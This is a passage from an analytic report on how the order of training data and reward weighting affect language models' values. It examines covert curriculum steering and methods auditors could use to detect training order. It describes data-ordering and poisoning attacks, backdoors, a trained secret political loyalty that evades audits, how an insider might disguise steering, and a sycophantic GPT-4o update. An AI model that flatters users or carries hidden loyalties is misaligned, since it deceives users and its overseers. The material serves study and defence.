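Some kinds of data can be effective even when added late in training. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents about well-behaved AI by adding them only in the last 10% of training.

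### Changing β partway through

An objective's strength can also change during a run. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained Mistral-7B with DPO along two paths that ended at the same β. Path A used β = 0.01 for 200 steps. Path B used β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then β = 0.01 for another 200.

Pollanen tested the models on a few fixed questions. The margin is the log-probability per token of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one, so a positive margin means the model favours the correct answer. The table gives averages over five random seeds.

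| | Path A | Path B | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Following a format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Path B was worse on all three for every seed. Pollanen concludes that time at a higher β does damage that lowering β later doesn't repair, and calls this hysteresis, the physics term for a system's state depending on its past settings.

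The experiment doesn't establish this, because Path B also had twice as many steps. Even in the ideal case, where order makes no difference, the two paths could end at different models. Path A gives the preference data a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. If Path B's second stage uses the first-stage model as its reference, the total weight is 1/0.02 + 1/0.01 = 150.

A control run at β = 0.01 for 400 steps would isolate the effect of the path if it restarted the same way after step 200, including any optimiser reset or change of reference policy. If that model also scored about −0.12 on logic, the extra training would be responsible, whereas if it stayed near +0.29, the cause would be the time at β = 0.02. Running β = 0.01 first and β = 0.02 second would test order directly, since both runs would have the same number of steps and the same total weight.

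Some of Pollanen's other results make the extra steps a plausible cause. In a separate one-seed sweep, 200 steps at β = 0.02 gave a logic margin of −0.02, close to the +0.04 at β = 0.01. Pollanen also treats a larger β as stronger pressure to fit the preferences, whereas at the DPO optimum a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. On that reading, the first half of Path B was the gentler half. A 200-step run may be far from the optimum, so neither reading is certain to apply.

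The measurements are also fragile. There were only three logic questions, and in the sweep at β = 0.01 the model was clearly right on one and wrong on the other two. The average margin was +0.16 at β = 0.008, −0.06 at 0.009 and +0.04 at 0.010. Pollanen describes a sharp transition in this region, but the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.13 at β = 0.006, so chance could explain these sign changes. The gap of 0.41 between the two paths is larger and harder to attribute to chance.

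### Reward weights that change during training

Because objectives improve at different rates, some recent methods adjust the reward weights as training proceeds.

In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for correct formatting. With equal weights, the correctness reward levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps. The formatting reward stayed near zero until then and rose afterwards. Once a reward has levelled off, its remaining variation is mostly noise, but a fixed weight keeps adding that noise to the updates.

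The method sets each reward's weight in proportion to its coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) in the current batch. Suppose 90% of responses pass a harmlessness check and 10% pass a helpfulness check, each worth 1 point. The coefficients are 1/3 and 3, so harmlessness gets a weight of 0.1 and helpfulness 0.9. If harmlessness then deteriorates, its weight rises again.

The weights therefore depend on the model's current state, so two models with different starting points would train on different mixtures of the same rewards. This could reduce path dependence, because each model would get more training on whatever it does badly. The weighting could also override the developer's intended balance, which He and colleagues allow for by letting the developer multiply the weights by fixed priorities.

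Changing the weights raised average accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark by only 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points across two model sizes and two reinforcement learning algorithms.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* scales all the rewards together during training. After each step, the method multiplies the next step's rewards by a factor of up to 2 if the model has extended the Pareto frontier found so far, and halves them if it hasn't. The paper tests this on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

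With a simple algorithm called REINFORCE, the method improved average results on all three objectives for two of the three sets of starting weights. When accuracy had half the weight, for example, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 80.5%, and the average answer length fell from 837 to 827 tokens. With equal weights, answers became shorter but accuracy and clarity fell. The researchers suggest that the multiplier made the updates too aggressive in that case.

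A schedule fixed in advance can also matter. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents, with additional rewards for the quality of their reasoning. Reducing the weight of these rewards linearly gave the worst results of the schedules compared, with an average drop of 2.35 points in exact-match accuracy. The paper's own declining schedule came first or second on every dataset, while constant weights were stable but less effective. The paper attributes the linear schedule's poor results to withdrawing the extra rewards too early.

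This comparison has the same weakness as the one on safety data, because a schedule that withdraws a reward early also gives it less weight in total. A fairer test would give the reward the same average weight under every schedule. The experimenter would then train all the models further with identical weights to see whether the differences last.

### Differences that unlearning exposes

Further training can also make a difference grow. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied attempts to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model, for instance because someone has a legal right to have their data deleted. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had been trained from scratch without those data, a standard called retrain equivalence. Retraining is expensive, so developers often use "local" methods, which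 need only the data to be forgotten. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to raise the loss on those data.

Yu and colleagues prove that such a method can't generally reach retrain equivalence from every training history. Their theorem concerns linear regression with more parameters than data points. Two models start at zero and train on datasets A and B in opposite orders. Each stage minimises squared error plus a penalty for moving away from the previous stage's model. The two models almost always end with different parameters, as in the earlier example with two losses and one parameter.

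Both models then undergo the same gradient ascent on the same data. The pull away from the targets gets stronger as the error grows, so the model with the larger error moves faster. In each direction of parameter space that affects predictions on the forgotten data, the gap between the models follows

gap after t steps = (1 + λ)^t × gap before unlearning,

where λ is positive and depends on the data and the step size. With λ = 0.1, a gap of 0.001 grows to 0.12 after 50 steps and to 14 after 100. Ordinary gradient descent on the same data would multiply the gap by 1 − λ at each step, so it would shrink.

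The theorem shows that, after enough steps, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on new inputs is at least a positive constant times (1 + ρ)^(2t), where ρ is a weighted average of the λ values. The predictions eventually move so far apart that at most one of the models can be close to the retrained one. The theorem does not cover methods that also train on the data to be kept.

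By the same formula, unlearning cannot reveal any difference between two linear models that make exactly the same predictions on the forgotten data, however much they differ elsewhere. If their predictions on that data do differ, the gap grows in the same way whatever caused it, so the growth is not specific to training order.

### Unlearning in language models

Yu and colleagues then tested five pretrained Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model in four stages: following instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The first three always came in that order, while the refusal stage came first, second, third or last. They then used the same procedure to make each resulting model unlearn the refusals.

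The table shows how much the average log-probability of 21 refusal phrases fell after one pass of gradient ascent. Larger numbers mean more forgetting. The two largest models used a smaller step size, so their numbers aren't comparable with the others.

| Position of refusal stage | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
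| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

In every model, unlearning weakened refusal least when refusal had been trained last. In the largest Qwen model, the refusal phrases even became more likely on average. Yu and colleagues also tried two gentler unlearning methods, and training refusal last led to the least forgetting in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. None of the other three positions consistently made refusal easiest to unlearn.

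The order also affected abilities that the procedure wasn't meant to change. After gradient ascent, the change in accuracy on school mathematics problems differed between orders by up to 24 percentage points for the 13-billion-parameter Llama model and 28 for the largest Qwen model.

Part of the explanation may be that a model trained on refusals last assigns them a higher probability. When a response is already almost certain, the gradient of its log-probability is close to zero, so gradient ascent changes the model slowly at first. But this can't be the whole explanation. On the two smaller Llama models, Yu and colleagues found pairs of models trained in different orders that gave nearly identical probabilities to the refusals and to the answers they were meant to keep, yet diverged within a few steps of unlearning. Comparing those probabilities before unlearning would have suggested that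 training order made no difference.

Most of these results come from one run per order, because the experiments were expensive. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller Qwen model with four random seeds. The confidence intervals for each order were narrow for the first few steps and then widened, so unlearning also magnified random differences. A divergence between two models therefore shows that their stages came in different orders only if it exceeds the divergence between repeated runs of one order.

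Training order can also determine whether unlearning one response makes a similar one less likely. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three responses to each of 40 unsafe prompts: a refusal and two differently worded offers to comply. They used all six possible orders, then made the model unlearn one of the two offers. In the two orders where the model had learned that offer first, both offers became less likely, which is what a developer trying to remove the behaviour would want. In the other four orders, only the offer targeted for unlearning became less likely.

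Gradient ascent is an unusual kind of training, and the theorem depends on its tendency to magnify differences. But ordinary fine-tuning seems able to expose a difference too, since in Sam and colleagues' study, when the safety data was introduced mattered most clearly after the models were trained on mathematics. Testing a model's present behaviour can therefore miss differences that affect how it responds to the next round of training, just as conversation alone would have missed differences in how Baines and colleagues' dispatchers acted.

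## Could a developer steer a model's values covertly through the curriculum?

Steering is covert when a developer chooses the order of training for its effect on the model's values and hides that reason. Most developers choose the order for performance, so any effect on values is accidental. A developer could also steer openly, for example by announcing that it will introduce safety data a fifth of the way through pretraining to make the finished model more cautious.

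You can't tell from the schedule alone which of these happened, because they differ in what people knew and disclosed. NVIDIA gave performance as its reason for changing the order of its Nemotron-Cascade stages. Nothing suggests another motive, but a developer who had one could give the same explanation. An accidental effect can also become covert steering. For example, a company might choose an order for performance, discover that it makes the model speak more favorably about the company's own products, and keep the order for that reason without telling anyone.

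### An accidental shift at OpenAI

The best account of an unintended shift concerns changes to rewards rather than to the order of training. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

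OpenAI published no weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 1 point more than a flattering one, and three new signals each give the flattering answer 0.4 points more. The candid answer still leads by 0.6 if any one signal is added, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 if all three are, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

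The review process missed the problem. OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the users who tried the model in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test used for release decisions measured sycophancy, and the company released the model. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users.

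A developer who wanted to shift a model's values secretly would benefit from the same gaps and would know where they were. But early use and user feedback exposed the flattery within days, and OpenAI restored the previous version. To stay hidden, a deliberate shift would have to be subtler than the flattery or affect situations that few users encounter.

### Damaging a model by reordering clean data

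*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that the order of training data alone can harm a model. The attacker in the study could reorder training examples but not alter them. Each training step uses a small group of examples called a batch. The attacker either put whole batches in a harmful order or regrouped the examples into unrepresentative batches. The table gives accuracy on new examples, with a range across four ways of ordering the data.

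| | CIFAR-10 (images) | CIFAR-100 (images) | AG News (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Whole batches reordered | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Examples regrouped | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

The image classifiers got their best results on the first pass through the data, before the regrouping attack began, and mostly guessed at random afterwards. Reordering whole batches did less damage, and almost none to the text classifier.

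Even the middle row overstates the effect of batch order. When the attacker drew the data afresh on every pass, reordering whole batches lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100. However, after the attacker interfered with a single pass early in training, one CIFAR-10 model was still 3 points less accurate 90 passes later.

Shumailov and colleagues also made image classifiers respond to a hidden trigger, a pattern covering 30% of the picture. An attacker with access to the model got it to give a chosen label to 91% of test images carrying one such pattern, compared with about 10% after normal training. None of the training images carried the pattern. However, the attacker chose which clean images to show and which to repeat, so the training data differed from that of a normally trained model and the result is not purely an effect of order.

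A follow-up, *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), found that placing selected examples first reduced accuracy only modestly, and the model kept learning. Adding 200 specially made examples did more harm, even though the learner shuffled the data. Most of the tested models reached only 86% to 88% accuracy after five passes, compared with about 96% for normal training.

These experiments measured damage, whereas steering values requires producing a particular result. A post about the 2021 research on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, describes a hypothetical company that wants a secretly sexist credit-scoring system. The company collects data that represent the whole population, but begins training on ten rich men and ten poor women and relies on this early bias to make the system sexist. The post reports no experiment on credit scoring. Twenty examples would probably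 matter little after a long run on balanced data, unless what the model learned from them stopped it from learning better features later.

### Selecting what a model learns

The best evidence that the order of training data can do this comes from arithmetic. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained small two-layer networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 9,973. The networks started from the same parameters and saw the same 300,000 sums, about 0.3% of all possible ones, with only the order differing.

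| Order of the sums | Accuracy on new sums | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| First number rising in steps of 99, same order every pass | 99.5% | 487 |
| One random order, repeated every pass | 99.5% | 659 |
| A new random order every pass | 0.30% | 5,000 |
| Sorted by answer, same order every pass | 0.01% | 5,000 |

The third network memorised its training sums and learned almost nothing general. The fourth did no better than chance, even on the sums it had trained on.

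Networks often solve this kind of task by representing numbers as combinations of waves. In the first network, the dominant wave completed 101 cycles across the 9,973 numbers, or about one every 99 numbers, matching the step size in the ordering. LeDoux repeated the run with six random seeds, each with a different sample of sums, and the same wave dominated every time. No single sum contains information about steps of 99, so the network must have learned this from the order. The network with the repeated random order used other waves.

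Selecting these features is far from choosing a language model's values. The first two networks gave nearly the same answers, so the training order selected their internal features while barely changing their answers. To change a value trade-off, the order would have to select between features that agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere, like the suspicious keyword and the harmful intent in the earlier toy model.

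The task also suits the method unusually well. LeDoux acknowledges that almost any fixed order of these numbers contains a rhythm that helps with this kind of addition, and that the same may not hold in other domains. The networks trained on their sums in the same order hundreds of times, whereas the preference training stages described earlier made one to three passes through their data. The effect also shrinks when data are plentiful. On a smaller version of the task, with 26.5% of the possible sums, every order except sorting by answer worked, and a fixed order cut the number of passes by 9% to 32%. LeDoux ran the two failing orders with only one seed each, and one of the six runs with steps of 99 stalled at 20% to 25% accuracy.

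LeDoux also estimates that order accounts for 83% to 89% of the size of the total gradient in each pass, including when the data are reshuffled. With fresh shuffling, the contributions from order point in different directions on each pass and largely cancel, so the estimate doesn't mean that order determines most of what a model learns.

### How order compares with other levers

Developers have other ways to change a model's values, and most of them look stronger than the curriculum. The experiments below used different models and tests, so their figures can be compared only roughly.

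| Change | Effect | What differs in the training records |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse two stages (OrthAlign) | Harmless answers 88.1% or 92.7%; helpfulness wins 71.1% or 61.9% | The sequence |
| Replace 2% of fine-tuning examples (Baines and colleagues) | Charter-following falls from 90% to 13% | 164 examples |
| Add documents about well-behaved AI (Tice and colleagues) | Misaligned choices fall from 34% to 9% after post-training | A new dataset |
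| Add reward signals (OpenAI) | Noticeably more flattery; no figure published | The list of rewards |

Data can also change a model more selectively. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained Qwen models to covertly favour one politician. The models encouraged only users who already held extreme views to commit extreme acts on the politician's behalf, and otherwise behaved normally. When doctored conversations made up about 3% of the training data, a 7-billion-parameter model showed the loyalty in 55.5% of the conversations meant to trigger it and in none of the test conversations about other politicians.

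The small percentage is slightly misleading because Lamerton and Roger diluted the doctored conversations with ordinary ones, and the model still saw doctored material about 48,000 times. Simpler effects need much less doctored data. They report that earlier work found about 250 doctored documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger) while pretraining models with up to 13 billion parameters.

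Reordering ordinary data would be a poor way to make a model loyal to a particular politician. If no example links the politician to special treatment, changing the order has little to emphasise. Rearranging helpfulness and harmlessness stages can shift the balance between two broad values already present in the data, but it can't easily single out one person, product or political question.

The effect of doctored data also depends on when it appears in training. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), doctored examples worked best when spread evenly through training. When they came at the beginning, later training on 100,000 clean examples removed almost all of their effect. Someone who tampers with data therefore has to consider the order, but the effect comes mostly from the examples themselves.

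Reordering training data leaves less evidence than doctoring it. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate 100 conversations sampled from the dataset with 3% doctored material. The model gave three of them its highest level of concern, and one of those three was doctored. They argue that even one flagged example is enough to prompt an investigation. A developer who only rearranges legitimate datasets leaves no doctored example to flag and doesn't change the list of datasets.

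A developer could also easily explain an unusual order of training stages as an engineering choice, since developers such as NVIDIA already rearrange their stages for performance. If the developer said that preference training comes last because it repairs the model's writing style, a reviewer would have no obvious reason to object.

Steering a model's values through the curriculum is more secret than changing the data only when outsiders can inspect the data but not the schedule. If nobody outside the company sees the data, changing them is just as secret and far more effective. If outsiders can see both, they can ask about the order and test alternatives.

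### Choosing an order by trial

Developers would find it hard to steer a model's values by planning the order of training stages in advance. Sweeney's bracket formula for predicting the better of two orders performed close to chance under the optimiser that developers normally use, and a seven-stage pipeline like NVIDIA's has 5,040 possible orders.

However, a developer could avoid the need for prediction by training several versions in different orders, testing them all and releasing the one whose values they prefer. Suppose each order's harmlessness score is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 6 possible orders of three stages would then score about 2.5 points above the average, and the best of the 24 orders of four stages about 3.9 points above. The extra 18 runs would add less than 1.5 points, and errors in the tests would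 reduce the gain further. If random seeds cause as much variation as order does, the developer could get the same result by choosing among seeds.

Training order might be more useful for hiding a weakness than for changing how a model behaves at release. Sam and colleagues found that two starting times for safety data gave about equally good results until they trained the models further on mathematics. A developer could in principle choose a schedule that makes a model cautious enough to pass release tests but less cautious once customers fine-tune it. No one attempted this on purpose in the experiments covered so far, and the developer would need to know roughly what customers would train on.

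### No documented case

No developer is known to have covertly steered a model's values through training order. Such steering would be hard to recognise from outside, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

The closest real incident is an alleged act of sabotage at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. In October, Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance had confirmed firing an intern for allegedly interfering with the training of its AI models. According to the South China Morning Post, an internal notice accused the intern of tampering with code out of dissatisfaction with how the team shared its resources. The intern repeatedly denied wrongdoing, and ByteDance took legal action. These reports do not mention the model's values or the order of its training data.

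The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a case closer to the question of values, in which a publicly deployed model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The abstract does not attribute this behaviour to training order, and many other causes could produce it.

### Who could do it

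A company's leadership has the easiest route, because it controls the data, the schedule, the tests and the decision to release. It mainly needs to keep its reasons secret. The engineers who run the stages don't have to know why an executive preferred one order to another, though anyone who saw the comparison of values might guess. *AI Integrity* (2026), which analyses attempts to tamper with AI models, says that executives deserve particular scrutiny because they may face unusual temptation to subvert very capable systems. But an executive with that much control could also change the data or the rewards, and would have little reason to change only the order of the stages unless somebody was checking the data and rewards.

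A few employees acting alone would need influence over the training schedule, or over which trained version the company releases, and a way to measure the effect they wanted without drawing attention to it. Colleagues would probably reject a training order that lowered benchmark scores, so the employees could use only orders that performed about as well as the alternatives. Each of OpenAI's updates includes many small adjustments, and in a process like that, one more change with a plausible technical reason might attract little attention.

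Unlike a developer, an intruder may be able to change only the order of the training data. A reader commenting on *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, objected that anyone who can change the order should be able to change the data too. Another reader replied that many attacks can change only the order. Shumailov and colleagues support this reply, noting that the storage system, the operating system and the software that samples examples all affect the order, and that different parties may control them in a large project.

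But access of this kind mostly affects the order of examples within a stage. The company's staff choose the order of the stages and would notice if it changed. An intruder also can't easily train several versions and pick one, so damaging a model is much more realistic than giving it a chosen set of values. *AI Integrity* likewise treats degrading a model's capabilities as easier than giving it a systematic ideological bias. It describes nation-states as the most likely attackers overall, though the diplomatic consequences of getting caught restrain them.

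LeDoux worries more about values changing by accident. Developers increasingly use one AI model to generate or select the training data for another. If the teacher model's training rewards it for the student's performance, the teacher could drift towards training orders that speed up learning but also shape the student in ways nobody chose. LeDoux did not test this, but AI agents already choose training settings in the LLMZero system described earlier. Any resulting change in values would be easy to miss because measured performance would be improving.

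## What traces of training order can be read from a finished model?

Someone who can't see a developer's training schedule may still be able to infer part of it from the model. Three methods published in 2025 and 2026 look for traces of training order, one in the model's activations, one in its weights, and one in the probabilities it gives to text.

### Recency in a model's activations

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, built a model with a known training history. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random aliases such as "sjdhf", so that the model couldn't use what it had learned about them in pretraining, and split the aliases into six groups. They then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions and answers about one group after another, with five passes through each group's data. The groups differed only in the people they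 covered.

After the sixth stage, they asked the model about each alias in a form it had never seen in training, such as "What does sjdhf mean?" They recorded its activations, the numbers that a layer of the network computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for each group to get six points, called centroids, c1 to c6. They then averaged the difference c1 − c6 over several runs and questions to get an axis. The six centroids fell along this axis in the exact order of training, and in a suitable two-dimensional view they lay on a straight line.

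The first and last groups define the axis, so their places at the ends of the line are partly built in. This doesn't fix the order of the four groups in between, which random placement would get right only 1 time in 24. The same axis also worked on two further runs that weren't used to compute it. Even c5 − c6, which uses only the last two groups, put the earlier groups in the right order, although c1 − c2 and c2 − c3 misplaced a few neighbouring groups.

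Averages can line up even when individual aliases overlap, so probes, simple linear classifiers that read the activations, were trained on 80% of the aliases and tested on the rest. They distinguished the first group from the sixth with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart, especially early ones. Accuracy was about 80% with more natural aliases such as "prickly cyan mouse", and about 85% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with LoRA. A model can also learn to report this information. After extra training to say which stage an alias came from, a model fine-tuned in two stages answered correctly for 79.8% of new aliases.

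Accuracy fell to 50% when the model had trained on all six groups mixed together from the start, when it had no fine-tuning, and when the researchers shuffled the probes' labels. To test whether the probes were just detecting stronger activations or greater confidence about recent material, the researchers matched early and late examples on six statistics of the activations, or on seven statistics of the output scores. This made little difference at most positions in the text.

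However, the signal reflects more than training order. Retraining the model on one of the earlier groups moved that group to the "most recent" end and sometimes reversed the order of the groups that had originally followed it. Training for fifteen passes through a group's data instead of five also made the group look more recent. A developer could presumably disguise the training order by briefly repeating an early stage at the end.

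Further training on all six groups mixed together weakened the signal but did not remove it. After 30 passes, the probes still distinguished the first group from the sixth 63% of the time, or 60% with the natural aliases.

The method would be harder to apply to values. Helpfulness and harmlessness data differ in subject and style, so a probe could separate them perfectly without detecting when the model saw them. An auditor would need comparison models trained in both orders to see which one the audited model resembled. The signal was also much weaker when every person appeared in both training stages, with different questions in each. Probes then identified a training question's stage only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed that signal completely.

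### Comparing two models trained in opposite orders

*Commutator Memory* looks for the trace in the weights. For one small step on each of two datasets, the difference between the A-then-B model and the B-then-A model is roughly η² times the Lie bracket. Anyone who has the initial model and both datasets can compute the bracket, b. Given two finished models that come from opposite orders, Sweeney takes the dot product

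s = (θ1 − θ2) · b.

If model 1 trained on A first, the difference points along the bracket and s is positive, while s is negative if it trained on B first.

The earlier example with two losses and one parameter shows why the test needs both models. With a starting point of 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, A then B ends at 2.53 and B then A at 2.52. The bracket is 1, so the difference of 0.01 has the right sign. With only one model, we would have to compare it with a reference point, such as 2.5, where the parameter would end if neither step changed the other's gradient. Both models end above 2.5, so both would look like A then B. Curvature shifts both upward by more than the order separates them, and subtracting one from the other cancels the shared shift.

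Sweeney tested this on four language models, using pairs of text sources such as code and news. The sign was right in 66 of 72 cases, or 92%, compared with 50% by chance. It was right in all 36 cases on the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and in 30 of 36 on the two smaller ones. When the test used one finished model instead of two, accuracy was 78% on the 4-billion-parameter model and no better than chance on the others. The 72 cases repeat six pairs of sources across models and random seeds, so they are weaker evidence than 72 unrelated cases.

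The conditions are far from those of a real audit. Each model took a single step of plain gradient descent on each dataset. The tester also needs the finished models from both orders, but a developer normally trains in only one, so someone would have to train the second model for the test.

Developers also usually train with AdamW, for which the plain bracket predicts order effects poorly. Sweeney derived a version that accounts for the optimiser's running averages. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it predicted the direction of the difference between the two orders almost perfectly (cosine 0.998). But computing it requires the optimiser's stored state from just before the two steps, which model weights don't include.

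The trace also fades within far fewer steps than a real training stage takes. Sweeney continued training 20 pairs of 4-billion-parameter models, giving both models in each pair the same data from a third source. In the 18 pairs that began with a clear trace in the right direction, the median share of the trace remaining was 27% after 4 steps, 14% after 8 and 7% after 16. Some traces reversed, and in both pairs trained on code and legal text, the trace pointed strongly in the wrong direction within four steps, so the test would have given the wrong order.

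### Checking a model against a known data order

The order of individual texts in pretraining leaves much longer-lasting traces. The probability a model gives a text jumps when the model trains on it, then gradually falls back. In an example from Potts (2026), *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a text once. Its loss on the text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55 over the next 175. So a finished model gives, on average, slightly higher probabilities to texts it saw later.

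An early study of the Pythia models found no sign that they memorised later training data more than earlier data. Potts suspects that the study missed the effect because it counted only passages that the models could reproduce word for word. According to *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics, studies with better methods have since confirmed the effect.

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use training order to test whether one developer's model derives from another's. The tester needs texts from the original model's training run and the position of each text in that run. For each text, the tester takes the log-probability under the suspect model and subtracts the log-probability under an unrelated model, to correct for some texts being easier to predict than others. The test statistic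 is the rank correlation between these differences and the texts' positions in training.

If the original developer shuffled the data at random and the suspect model has no connection with that run, every order of the texts is equally likely to match the suspect model's probabilities. For example, five texts have 120 possible orders, so a perfect match would happen by chance 1 time in 120. The same reasoning gives an exact p-value for any number of texts, whatever they contain.

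The correlation is typically only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many texts. A correlation of 0.01 is about one standard error from zero with 10,000 texts and about ten with a million.

The threshold the tester chooses is the false-positive rate, so at 1% the test flags an unrelated model 1% of the time. Six models unrelated to the Pythia training orders all had p-values above 0.1. Methods that compare two models' outputs don't guarantee a false-positive rate. When Kuditipudi and colleagues applied such a method to two Pythia models trained independently on similar data, it wrongly indicated that the models were related, with a p-value of about 0.00001.

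The rate of missed cases has to be measured. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters. By their published p-values, a 1% threshold would catch 38 of them. The three it would miss all had 1.4 billion parameters and were considerably worse than the original models at predicting pretraining text, with a loss between 4.5 and 5.6 compared with about 3.

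A black-box variant of the test works when a service returns text without probabilities. The tester gives the model the start of each training text and checks whether the next token it generates matches the original. With one answer for each of 3 million prompts, the test gave a p-value of 0.00016 on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. When the service returns probabilities, Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a test would cost about $179 at the May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini.

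Other tests used text from an unknown source, without access to the model that wrote it. One method matched short phrases against the training data and needed at least several hundred thousand tokens of text. Another retrained copies of the original model on the last part of its data in new orders and needed a few hundred tokens, but most of those experiments used models with only 3 million parameters.

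The order of pretraining data remains detectable for a long time. In a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the order of the data from the first 70,000 steps was still clearly detectable after 70,000 more. Comparing a model's probabilities with the training order also revealed an apparent labelling error. One widely used Pythia model is documented as trained on the deduplicated version of the dataset, but its probabilities matched the training order of the version with duplicates (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰). An auditor could use the same comparison to check a developer's account of a training run.

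However, the test can't recover an unknown order, and its guarantee covers only texts that were shuffled together, whereas developers choose the order of training stages deliberately. If a model gives harmlessness responses higher probabilities than helpfulness ones, that may be because refusals are formulaic and easy to predict, rather than because harmlessness came last. Even if a developer had ordered two stages by coin toss, the right order would match by chance half the time, because there are only two possible orders.

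### Recovering the order of stages from checkpoints

Saved checkpoints make the order of stages easier to establish. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) works out which model in a collection came from which, using only the probabilities the models give to text. Fine-tuning raises a model's probabilities for its training examples, and models trained from it later tend to inherit the increase. If one model shows the increase only on mathematics and another shows it on both mathematics and summarisation, the first is probably the parent of the second, which would mean the mathematics training came first.

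They built 25 family trees, mostly of seven models each, from base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the actual training examples, their two methods found the right parent 84% and 74% of the time, compared with about 17% by chance. With similar examples that the models hadn't trained on, the figures fell to 50% and 56%.

The approach requires every intermediate model and a complete list of the training tasks. A final model alone would show an increase on both tasks whichever came first. *WARP* (2026) has a related limit, since it estimates the mix of domains in a model's fine-tuning data from the weights, but not their order in training.

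### How the three methods compare

| | Recency probe | Opposite-order comparison | Provenance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Krasheninnikov and colleagues | *Commutator Memory* | Kuditipudi and colleagues |
| Access needed | Activations, plus examples known to come from each stage | Weights of the initial model and both finished models, plus both datasets | Training texts with their positions, plus the model's probabilities or text |
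| What it recovers | How recently the model saw a group of examples | Which of two models had which order | Whether a model derives from a particular training run |
| Largest model tested | 8 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | 12 billion parameters |
| Training tested | Up to six fine-tuning stages | One step on each dataset | Full pretraining, then fine-tuning |
| Main result | Over 90% accuracy, first stage against last | 92% accuracy | 38 of 41 derived models caught at a 1% threshold |
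| After further training | 63% accuracy after 30 mixed passes | Median of 7% of the trace left after 16 steps | Still detectable after 70,000 steps |

### From a trace to a change in values

Even if an auditor proved that a developer had trained harmlessness before helpfulness, they would still have to compare the model with one trained in the opposite order to show that the order changed the balance between the two values. The difference might be negligible, as it was for instruction following in Bhandari and colleagues' UltraFeedback runs.

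Training order can leave a readable trace in a model without measurably affecting its behaviour. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Commutator Memory*, the test identified the order in 16 of 18 cases. But in a separate experiment on that model, the difference in loss on new text between the two orders was too small to measure reliably in 62 of 90 runs.

Sweeney's method gives some information about what the order changed, because the bracket predicts which tokens account for the difference in loss between the two orders. For code and news, these tokens included names such as "Facebook" and "Amazon". On the 4-billion-parameter model, reducing the training weight of the ten tokens with the largest predicted share closed a median of 32% of the gap, while doing the same to control tokens had almost no effect. This is causal evidence about loss on ordinary text. Sweeney did not test cases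 where two values conflict, so an auditor interested in values would need to repeat the analysis on such cases.

No examination of the model alone can establish intent, because the same training run produces the same weights whatever the developer's reasons for it.

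## What would an auditor need in order to detect such steering?

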